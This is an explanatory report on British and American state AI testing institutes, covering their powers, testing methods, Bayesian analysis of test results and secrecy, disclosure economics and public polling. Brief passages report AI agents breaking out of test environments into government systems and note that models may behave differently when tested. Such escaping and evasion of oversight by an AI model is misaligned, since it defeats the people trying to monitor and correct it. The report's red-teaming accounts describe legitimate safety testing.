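# Public Reassurance and Legitimacy as Functions of State AI Testing Institutes

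## What are state AI testing institutes, and what have they promised the public?

A state AI testing institute is a government body that measures the capabilities and safeguards of advanced AI models. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often before their public release. Developers take part voluntarily, and neither institute can stop a release. Officials, especially in Britain, have cited this testing as a reason for public confidence. Critics respond that because the institutes have no enforcement power and often don't publish their results, the testing mostly makes a release look approved.

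### Origins, names and powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. His government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, he announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

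AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for most of its existence. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged that department with the business department and returned digital policy to the culture department, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the result looked like technology policy scattered across government. AISI remains a government research body, and the House of Commons committee that oversees the merged department has begun scrutinising it.

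The American institute has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, under a 2023 executive order by President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Axios recounted in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change fits President Trump's order that the executive branch write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Open Magazine described in *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Most of the centre's agreements and evaluations carry the older abbreviation, CAISI, so this report uses it.

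CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Commerce Department. It has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, and no permanent director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Its place in government is also not fully settled. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a Reuters story relaying a report by The Information.

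AISI and CAISI have rather different official jobs. AISI's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said it would work "for the public interest" and provide "publicly accountable evaluations". CAISI's official task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it industry's main point of contact in government. It is to test for national security risks, assess foreign models and guard against other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The list does not include informing or reassuring the public. The promise of public confidence is therefore mainly British, though American tests may also give confidence to people who hear about them.

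Neither AISI nor CAISI can compel companies to cooperate. The 2023 paper states that AISI "is not a regulator". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill. In the United States, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* states that companies work with CAISI "on a voluntary basis".

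This may change in Britain. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government tabled a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The two positions may be compatible, since the government could have the power to test some models without companies having to submit all of them.

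Other governments have copied the idea. The New York Times lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain, several of which had British help. Australia's centre opened in 2026, a year after AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, travelled there to meet government leaders.

### How a pre-deployment test runs

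A pre-deployment test is an outside body's evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. Neither institute can demand a model, so testing starts with an agreement. In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and the parties have since updated them. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models.

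Testers often get access that customers do not. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether a model knows a great deal about nerve agents or nothing at all. Testing whether the refusals hold up is a separate job, and for that the safeguards have to be on. Some of the American work takes place in classified settings. According to The New York Times, AISI's researchers do not learn how developers train their top models, although AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts could be true at different levels of detail.

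Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out their testing methods during the institute's first year in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The least resource-intensive method is an automated question set, where a second language model grades the model's answers against a rubric written by experts. In an agent evaluation, testers give the model software tools and a longer task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies probably come closest to what a worried citizen would ask, which is whether the model makes a dangerous person more dangerous. However, they are slow, and AISI considers it impractical to run them for every area of concern.

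With little time before a release, testers have to ration the expensive methods. AISI's pilot scheme had three tiers:

| Tier | What testers do | When they do it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | First, to spot possible concerns | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual probing, new attack strategies, some expert red teaming | When light tests suggest a relevant jump in capability | 1–2 weeks |
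| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, possibly a human uplift study | After a large jump or a worrying standard result | Several weeks |

If the light tests miss something, nobody runs the heavier ones. AISI listed this weakness as an open question.

A score also needs a comparison, so AISI compares models with people or with earlier models. In spring 2026, for example, it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually take 20 hours. Some questions also have to stay secret, because a test overstates a model's ability if the model was trained on the questions. One such secret test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that is CAISI's first benchmark with the company Scale AI. Scale tried it on about 30 models and found that even when a model recognised a question as potentially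 dangerous, it still answered in most scenarios, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The institutes then report their findings to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads an AISI red team, told The New York Times that the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". He was speaking after his group had got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips in about six hours. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and developers do decide whether to make them.

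The developer alone decides whether to release a system, and the 2023 paper stated explicitly that AISI would bear no responsibility for that decision. If the institute and the company disagree about the danger, nothing obliges the company to act. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, drew attention to this gap. A minister can ask companies to hold a system back, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes him telling companies that they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks.

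The last step is publication, though it doesn't always happen. The institute may publish its own findings, or the developer may summarise them in the system card, the document that describes a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public over fears about hacking, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it released findings six days after the announcement. But AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and CAISI stopped publishing its reports during 2026.

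### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Reassurance here means that the public or politicians worry less because they know a model was tested, which can happen even if no one learns the result. Reassurance is earned when it matches what the test found and outsiders have good reason to believe the findings.

That distinction draws on one that the philosopher Onora O'Neill has made since her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, between trust, which people place in others, and trustworthiness, which those others have or lack. In her 2013 talk *What We Don't Understand About Trust*, she breaks trustworthiness down into competence, honesty and reliability. It is also specific to a task: she might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class but not to drive the school minibus. O'Neill therefore thinks that "more trust" is a poor goal. In her view, people should trust the trustworthy and withhold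 trust from the rest, and they need evidence they can use to do that. A survey showing high public trust in a testing institute would not, on its own, establish that the institute deserves it. The institute might be excellent at measuring hacking skill but weak on biology, and be trusted equally on both by people who cannot tell the difference.

Writers on AI often confuse two senses of legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, an institution is legitimate if people accept it as rightful. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it deserves that acceptance. The sociologist Mark Suchman gave the standard descriptive definition in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of its society. David Beetham's account in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) falls between the two senses. He objected to treating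 legitimacy as mere belief, and asked whether power follows established rules, whether beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and whether the ruled have shown consent. A government test could easily give a release legitimacy in Suchman's sense, but whether the release deserves it depends on what the testers found and what the developer then did.

The basis for trusting AISI also depends on a person's access to its work. AISI exists primarily to inform governments, so a minister may see confidential results and can question the scientists who produced them. Citizens usually can't do either, so they have to rely on the minister's word or on news headlines. Legislators have more access than citizens but less than ministers, since they can summon witnesses but can't see every file.

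Politicians also have their own reasons for wanting the public to feel confident. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in November 2026 that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. It said that recent incidents had damaged that trust, including AI agents breaking out of test environments and getting into government systems. The 2023 paper had already expressed the hope that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption". A government with that aim benefits from public reassurance whether or not it is justified. The committee, however, wanted more than reassurance, including legal powers of access to models and independent checks on developers' safety claims.

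### "Public confidence", but no "safe" label

Sunak made the political case for AISI to The New York Times. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he said. "That is the job of democratic institutions." The reasoning is that developers have a financial stake in the result, so someone else, accountable to voters, should check their work.

*Early lessons*, by staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), turned this idea into a promise. It says that outside evaluators can test what companies assert about their models, and that this "supports public confidence and safety, by eliminating real or perceived conflicts or biases". But the founding paper had already said that the goal of AISI's evaluations would not be to "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", though that is the conclusion most people would want to draw from them. *Early lessons* also cautions that the science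 is "too nascent" for an evaluation to serve as certification.

These statements can be consistent because they concern confidence in different things. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block requests for help with a biological weapon. If AISI attacks the safeguards and reports how long they held, the public has better grounds for believing or disbelieving that particular claim, even if nobody declares the whole model safe. A test can also justify some confidence in the oversight system, since it shows that a competent outsider is looking. This is a modest and reasonable thing for a government to offer.

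People who trust the testing may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. They can easily hear "Government scientists tested it" as "it passed", and Sunak's metaphor of marking homework makes this more likely, because a teacher who marks homework gives a grade. AISI has said that it won't grade models. Its role is closer to giving developers feedback and leaving them to decide whether to release the model.

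The word "perceived" is also awkward. Removing a real conflict of interest makes a safety claim more trustworthy, but removing only the appearance of one makes people trust the claim more without improving it, which is the outcome O'Neill warns against. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill for access can't assume it has removed the real conflict.

Honest testing should sometimes lower confidence, but the promise does not obviously allow for that. According to The New York Times, AISI's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. These findings give people good reason to think well of the testers, but little reason to worry less about the models unless the developers have closed the gaps and someone has checked the fixes.

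## How much should it reassure anyone that a government tested a model?

The fact that a government tested a model should, on its own, reassure almost nobody, because it is equally true of models that did well and models that did badly. News that the testers found no serious hazard is more reassuring, but how much more depends on how often the test misses hazards and whether the public would have heard about a bad result. The effects of both factors can be roughly estimated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

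### A worked example

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If 200 models in every 1,000 are dangerous and 800 are safe, the odds that any one of them is dangerous are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. When news about a model arrives, the rule is:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing that news about a dangerous model divided by the chance of hearing it about a safe one. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the model is dangerous, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

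Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it has a serious hazard its developer's safeguards don't contain. The government announces that it has tested the model, and it would have announced this whatever the test found. Because the announcement was certain whether the model was dangerous or safe, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of danger stays at 20%. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) called this kind of signal "neutral", because it is equally likely in every state of the world and so doesn't change anyone's beliefs.

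Now suppose the government publishes a pass, and does so only when the test finds no hazard. The test is decent but imperfect. It misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. For 1,000 models like this one, the results are:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test finds no hazard | 60 | 760 | 820 |
| Test finds a hazard | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| All models | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

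Of the 820 models that pass, 60 are dangerous, or about 7%. The formula gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 0.32 gives odds of about 0.08 to 1, which is a probability of about 7%.

So a pass from this test is real evidence, because it divides the odds of danger by a little over three, whatever they were before. But how worried someone should be afterward also depends on how worried they were to begin with. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being dangerous should lower that estimate to about 24%, which is still higher than the first person's estimate before the test.

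The value of a pass depends mostly on how often the test misses dangerous models. If it missed 70% of them instead of 30%, a pass would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 16%, rather than to 7%. Quadrupling the false alarms would raise that 7% only to 9%. To judge a pass, the public therefore needs to know what share of dangerous models would also pass. The AI Security Institute listed "low accuracy" among the drawbacks of its light automated tests, so a clean result from those alone should reassure people less than one that follows weeks of work by experts.

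One way a bare announcement of testing could still carry information is through selection. Testing is voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result might decline, which would make taking part mildly good news. Stahl and Strausz (2017) found that buyers learn nothing about the product from a missing certificate if they order the test themselves, but that a missing certificate suggests the seller has something to hide if the seller orders it. State testing doesn't fit either case neatly, because the government asks and the developer can refuse. Outsiders who see an untested model often can't tell whether the developer refused or the institute never asked.

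The other is repair. If developers fixed half of the 140 dangerous models that the test caught, 130 dangerous models would remain out of 1,000, and the announcement alone would justify lowering the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 13%. But that reassurance would come from the repairs, so people would need some reason to believe that the repairs happened and worked.

### What silence means

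If the institute publishes every pass, it doesn't need to announce failures. The 180 models without a published pass are the ones the test flagged, and 140 of them are dangerous, so a model without a published pass has about a 78% chance of being dangerous.

Suppose instead that the institute withholds half of all its results for security reasons that have nothing to do with what it found. The flagged models were going to meet with silence anyway. Now half of the passes join them, which adds 30 dangerous models and 380 safe ones. The silent group has 170 dangerous models and 420 safe ones, so silence means a 29% chance of danger (170 / 590). The same sum for other levels of secrecy gives:

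| Share of results withheld | Silent and dangerous | Silent and safe | Chance of danger, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 40 | 78% |
| 10% | 146 | 116 | 56% |
| 50% | 170 | 420 | 29% |
| 90% | 194 | 724 | 21% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Even a little secrecy makes the absence of a published pass a much weaker warning. Withholding one result in ten lowers the chance that a model without a published pass is dangerous from 78% to 56%, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small share of them adds many to this group. Failures then become harder to distinguish from results withheld for innocent reasons. A model with a published pass still has the same 7% chance of being dangerous at every level short of total secrecy.

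Secrecy also shifts suspicion from the developers of dangerous models to the developers of safe ones. At 50% secrecy, the makers of the 140 dangerous models that the test caught look much better than they should, while the makers of 380 safe models that passed look four times as risky as they would if their results were public.

The example assumes that the security reasons for secrecy are unrelated to the findings, but a report on a model that is good at designing pathogens is both more alarming and more likely to be secret than a report on one that isn't. That would make silence a worse sign than the table suggests, though nobody outside government can say how much worse. The American case is near the bottom row because CAISI no longer publishes its reports, so the public can learn almost nothing from its silence about any particular model.

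The average of the beliefs people might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal the belief they hold now. In the version with no secrecy, 82% of models get a pass, which lowers the belief to 7.3%, and 18% get silence, which raises it to 77.8%. The weighted average is 6% plus 14%, which is the original 20%. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this is the only restriction Bayes' rule places on how a signal can change a rational audience's beliefs.

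A testing programme can reassure the public about some models only if it raises worry about others. If people relax each time a government reports a good result, but never worry more when it reports nothing, they will end up more confident than the tests justify.

### Why silence ought to give bad news away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a box of apples to show what buyers should infer from a seller's silence. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can keep quiet but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. If the seller says "at least six", there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said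 "at least seven". Every seller except the one with the empty box therefore has a reason to speak up, a result economists call unravelling.

Milgrom reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can hide any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer's best policy is extreme scepticism, assuming that whatever the salesman hides is as bad as it could be. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

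This argument depends on several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful for state testing. If it held for AI models, governments would hardly need to publish anything. Developers with good results would publish them, everyone would infer that the others had worse results, and 78% would be the right answer for any developer that kept quiet.

An audience can infer bad news from silence only if it knows that the silent party has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gave the standard account of what happens when the audience doesn't know this. If some managers have no information about their firms to report, managers who are withholding bad news can pass for one of them. The public often doesn't know whether an institute has tested a given model, so silence may only mean that there was no test.

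Even when the public knows about a test, it rarely knows how much testing there was. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails whenever outsiders are unsure how much evidence the sender holds and the sender can't prove that there isn't more. For example, a fund manager can hide some bad years by presenting a long trading record as a shorter one. Similarly, a developer that reports three reassuring tests may have had three tests or thirty. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case where the buyer can't verify it for later work.

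The sender must also lose nothing by disclosing. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that when disclosure has a drawback, senders below some threshold of quality keep quiet, so their silence no longer points to the very worst. For an AI test, the main drawback is that a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon, or of how testers got past its safeguards, could be useful to an attacker.

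A developer's silence about a government test is more suspicious than the institute's, provided that the developer was free to speak. Like Grossman's seller, the developer wants a high price. The institute doesn't sell the model and gains nothing from a good result, so its silence isn't evidence that it is protecting a price. It may just be keeping an agreement.

The audience's options also matter. The apple buyer pays a little more for each extra apple, but most people face a cruder choice, such as whether to use a chatbot. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) finds that when the audience has only a few possible actions, the sender can sometimes withhold information without the audience inferring it. Suppose people will use any model with less than a 10% chance of being dangerous. A developer that could prove the chance is 1% would gain no users by distinguishing itself from one that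 can only show 7%, so both can make the same vague statement.

Finally, the audience has to be sceptical enough to draw the inference, and real people often aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple laboratory game in which players with private information could choose whether to reveal it, and they revealed good news and held back bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the senders predicted fairly accurately what receivers would do. That should worry anyone who hopes the public will interpret silence correctly, because people almost never learn the results of unpublished tests and so get even less feedback than the players in the laboratory.

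A related problem affects the results that are published. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, so a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Newspaper readers are in the same position when a developer picks three findings from a long test report. They should assume that these are the most favourable findings, even if all three are true.

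### Testers that reveal less than they know

Testers make choices of their own, though the discussion so far has treated them as only producing results for someone else to act on. Economists have studied why a tester might prefer to reveal little.

Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) models a monopoly certifier that charges sellers for its services. In a range of settings, its most profitable policy is to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Celik and Strausz's *Informative Certification* (2026) works through an extreme version, in which sellers' chances of having a good product range evenly from zero to 100%. Without certificates, buyers assume a product is average and pay 0.25 for it, while a product that is certainly good would earn 1. The certifier then offers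 every seller the same meaningless certificate for a fee of 0.25. Buyers assume that a seller without one is the worst possible, so every seller except the worst buys it. Buyers learn nothing about any certified seller, and the certifier's fees take all the money those sellers earn.

This partly fits the complaint that government testing merely makes releases look approved. Lizzeri's certifier is vague because vagueness earns it more in fees, whereas a state institute charges developers no such fee. The institute also has a reason to care about its own competence, since it mainly serves ministers and security agencies who want to know what the models can do. But the argument may still explain why developers want to be tested. If every other major developer can say that a government tested its model, one that can't will look bad, so all of them will want to be tested whether or not it is evidence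 of safety.

Celik and Strausz also distinguish between revealing what the seller already knows and running tests that produce new facts. In their model, a profit-seeking certifier does all of the revealing but too little of the testing, sometimes none. Most of the value of a government AI test comes from finding new facts, because a developer doesn't know every way around its own safeguards, and AISI's red team regularly finds new ones. Public funding removes the profit motive for skimping on this work, which is a fairly good argument for having a state tester.

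Even an unpaid certifier may have reason to be vague. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, found that a certifier that cared only about informing the public would still withhold some information if taking part was voluntary and cost firms something. A mediocre firm won't take part if the public will learn that it scored 55 out of 100, but it may if the public will learn only that it passed.

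In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's simplest case, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If taking part costs a firm 0.4 on the same scale, exact grading attracts only firms above 0.8, and the public learns nothing about the rest except that they stayed away. A pass mark of 0.5 with no further detail attracts every firm above 0.5 and halves the public's average squared error, from 0.043 to 0.021. Giving a plain pass from 0.4 to 0.8 and an exact score above that reduces the error further, to 0.011. Real labels follow a similar pattern. Among 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found only five with exact or fine grades, while all five of the mandatory labels they found had them.

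This is the most uncomfortable result for a voluntary state tester because it does not require bad motives. An honest institute that depends on developers' cooperation may decide, perhaps rightly, that a vague report on every leading model is better than a precise report on two. But the theory does not fully apply to AI testing. It treats quality as a single score, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen warn that it is unsuitable where failing on one attribute is enough to fail altogether, as with hazardous chemicals. Dangerous AI capabilities are much like that, since a model that helps people make nerve agents fails even if it is excellent in every other respect.

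The theory also assumes that firms know their own quality and that weak ones never apply, so no applicant fails. But AI developers do apply and get bad results, so it matters a great deal whether the public hears about failed attempts.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a biased party can gain by choosing the test, even when it conceals nothing. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so a perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Because half of the 60 defendants it points to are guilty, the judge convicts them all, twice as many as under a perfect investigation. This happens even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation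 works and the prosecutor reports every result truthfully.

The same trick works for models. Suppose the public will accept a model if its chance of being dangerous is no more than 10%, and 200 in 1,000 models are dangerous. Someone who wanted the public to accept as many models as possible would pick a test that never flags a safe model and misses about 44% of dangerous ones. About 889 models would pass, and about 89 of them would be dangerous, which is just within the 10% limit. A perfect test would pass only the 800 safe models.

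If people already use a model without a test, its developer has nothing to gain from a result that might put them off. AISI's record of finding safety gaps also suggests that it isn't set on clearing models. But governments that want wider adoption of AI share some of the prosecutor's incentives, and so do developers with a say in the scope of a test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) found that when sellers choose the test, simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to become the norm, and that a planner acting for society could do better by raising the standard.

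The public is also worse off than the judge, who sees how the investigation was designed and allows for it. Citizens usually can't see the questions in an AI test, some of which have to stay secret, so they can't work out how easy the test was to pass.

### What a pass leaves open

Full publication would deal with most of these problems, but a pass would still cover only what the testers examined. The AI Security Institute reported in its first-year account that performance varied greatly even between different kinds of hacking task, so a weak result on one was not enough to judge how much a model might help with another. The institute prioritised misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards, a broad but incomplete list.

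A pass is less reassuring when the test has a narrow scope. If half of the 200 dangerous models in the invented example are dangerous in some way that the test doesn't examine, it still catches 70 of the 100 within its scope. The other 100 look just like safe models to the testers, so 95 of them pass. Altogether, 125 dangerous models pass alongside 760 safe ones, and a model that passes has a 14% chance of being dangerous instead of 7%. The test and the publication rule haven't changed, but the public wanted to know whether the model was dangerous at all, and the test checked for only some dangers.

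Models also change after testing. A developer may update the model, connect it to web search or other software, or let customers train it further. People outside the company may build tools around it that bring out abilities nobody had seen. AISI named all of these as reasons to test again. The date of a test is therefore part of the result. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* models sellers whose only secret is how old their information is, and finds that those with fresh information pay to certify it while those with stale information stay silent. By the same reasoning, people should assume that an undated AI test is old.

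AISI has little time to test a model before its release, so it tries to save time by writing its methods, and even the likely form of its headline claims, before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the one the developer plans to release, though it said that defining "similar" was an unsolved scientific problem. More time would also help because testers can only report what they managed to get a model to do. AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be finding the most that a determined attacker could achieve. A failed attempt by a small team over two weeks is weak evidence about what thousands of users will manage in a year. A model may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use, so even a long and careful test could miss the danger.

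## Do people want governments to test AI, and does testing make them trust it more?

Large majorities of Americans and Britons want someone to test advanced AI before its release, and most would make the tests compulsory. There is much less evidence on whether testing makes people trust AI more. People can want AI tested without trusting a model just because it has been tested. Pollsters have often asked whether people want testing, but they seem never to have checked whether people worry less about a model after hearing that a government tested it.

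### Support for government testing in the United States

The closest match to CAISI's work is a question in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The pollsters told respondents that the US government and the leading developers had been arranging for government experts to test the most capable models before release, focusing on risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They gave an argument for this (it would catch serious risks early) and an argument against (it could give the government too much influence over companies and slow American development). Of the respondents, 59% supported government testing, 23% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

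The question left out the facts that the government can't stop a release and often doesn't publish what it finds. Knowing this might have changed some answers, so the 59% measures support for the idea of government testing more than informed approval of the existing arrangement. When the pollsters asked voters to choose between required and voluntary review, 65% chose required review and 22% chose voluntary review, which is what both CAISI and AISI offer.

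Other questions in the same poll show how much the wording matters:

| Proposal or statement | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models before release | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Put CAISI into law | 64% | 17% | 20% |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% | 9% |

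Respondents saw arguments on both sides of the first four items but none against the off switch. Two other statements, about keeping control of AI, also had no counterargument and got 82% and 84%. So a figure above 80% in an AI poll may be partly due to the question not mentioning drawbacks.

Another odd result is that a bill requiring companies to run safety tests polled 12 points better than testing by government experts, even though voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Voters may have liked the word "requiring", or been wary of the federal government as a tester. The poll can't separate these explanations because the two questions differed in both respects.

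Answers to forced-choice questions also depend on the alternative offered. The same voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, by 63% to 17%, and then preferred safety rules to a ban, by 66% to 21%. Similarly, the 65% who chose required review were comparing it only with voluntary review, and they might prefer some third arrangement.

Another poll, on 7 May 2026, found even more support. According to The Daily Signal's *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans*, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters backed vetting AI models before deployment. A quarter of the electorate is unlikely to have changed its mind in the five weeks between the polls, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in wording and method.

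The AI Policy Institute has a stake in what its polls find. In its *New Polling* (2026), which covers a January 2026 poll in contested House districts, an official of the AI Policy Network refers to "our polling" and uses it to call for AI legislation. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its survey, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, found that roughly 73% wanted AI regulated like medicines, with extensive testing before deployment. The AI Policy Institute found 68% support when it made a similar comparison with drug approval.

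Pollsters with less at stake have found similar views. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, reports that 68% of adults surveyed said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. The survey covered 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel in June and July 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Neither survey included a question about government testing, but the results make it unlikely that campaign groups invented the demand for outside checks. Sponsorship is more likely to have affected the size of the majorities than their direction.

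### Publishing results and blocking releases

*Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the survey company Verasight, reports a June 2026 poll of 1,690 American adults about rules that go further than either institute's present powers. In the poll, 89% supported requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share supported requiring an independent third party to review those systems before deployment. About 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

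The parties hardly differed. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans supported disclosure, and 83% and 80% supported the power to block. Strength of support varied more by age, with 63% of adults aged 65 and over strongly supporting disclosure, compared with 47% of those under 30.

These are impressive numbers, but the four answers to the disclosure question, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100%, so everyone had to support or oppose it, even people who had never thought about safety tests. They had no obvious reason to choose secrecy. The 55% who strongly supported disclosure may be a better guide to settled opinion. The question was also about companies' test results, so it doesn't directly show that people want AISI or CAISI to publish theirs, although it would be strange to want one and not the other.

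In the same survey, Verasight asked about a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether it was safe, 30% of people chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% took the option of saying they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Verasight's headline was that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic, which is right as a ratio, but most respondents didn't take a side.

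People were more willing to answer a general question. When asked who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. Many people therefore have a view about who should decide such disputes without knowing much about any particular one. This matters for testing institutes because they work on particular cases, and a citizen who supports independent review in principle may never hear how a case turned out.

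### Whom people would choose as the tester

When pollsters offer a choice of testers, more people usually choose independent experts than the government. In a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, 72% of adults said independent experts should test AI systems before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 48% chose the government and 37% chose each company. These figures total 157%, so respondents could evidently pick more than one tester, and many who chose independent experts may have been happy for the government to test as well.

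Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) asked about trust instead. Fathom surveyed 2,036 people between 28 August and 4 September 2025 on how much they trusted various groups to ensure that AI "is developed with proper guardrails". The results from the two surveys are:

| | Should test before release (Gallup) | Trusted to ensure guardrails (Fathom) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 72% | 56% |
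| Federal government | 48% | 42% (agencies) |
| AI companies | 37% | 50% |
| Elected officials in Washington | Not reported | 35% |

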